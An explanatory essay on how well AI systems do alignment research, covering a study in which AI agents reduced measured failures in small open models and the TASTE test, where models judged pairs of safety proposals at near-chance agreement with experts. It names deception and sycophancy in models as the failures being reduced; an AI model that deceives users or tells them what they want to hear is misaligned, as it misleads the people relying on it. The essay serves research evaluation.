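Two results from August 2026 show that AI can be much better at some parts of a researcher's job than at others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

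On this evidence, the system might be better than an experienced alignment researcher at reducing a failure once somebody has decided that it is worth reducing and how to measure it. In much of alignment research those decisions are the hard part, but somebody had already made them for these ten failures, so an agent could find out whether a method worked.

TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton, covers a different part of the job. A model has to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

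With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best result in August is barely distinguishable from guessing. Likewise, a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. The human figure of 77% is well short of full agreement, so some of the "right" answers are matters of opinion. The test can't rank the models reliably, but it gives no sign that newer ones have caught up with people.

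Models seem to judge research ideas better when an experiment can show which idea is better. Chan and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. With safety proposals, it may take years to learn whether one was worth pursuing, and even then nobody knows what a rejected alternative would have achieved.

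Poor judgement is especially harmful when computing is scarce. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing for 20 large experiments a year, and one in four of the ideas its researchers choose works, so it gets five improvements. An AI system writes a thousand times as many proposals, of which one in ten would work, but it can't tell which. If the laboratory lets the system choose, it can still run only 20 experiments and should expect two improvements. Yet the system would be worth a thousand times the staff who used to write proposals if it were measured by the hours people would need to write the same number.
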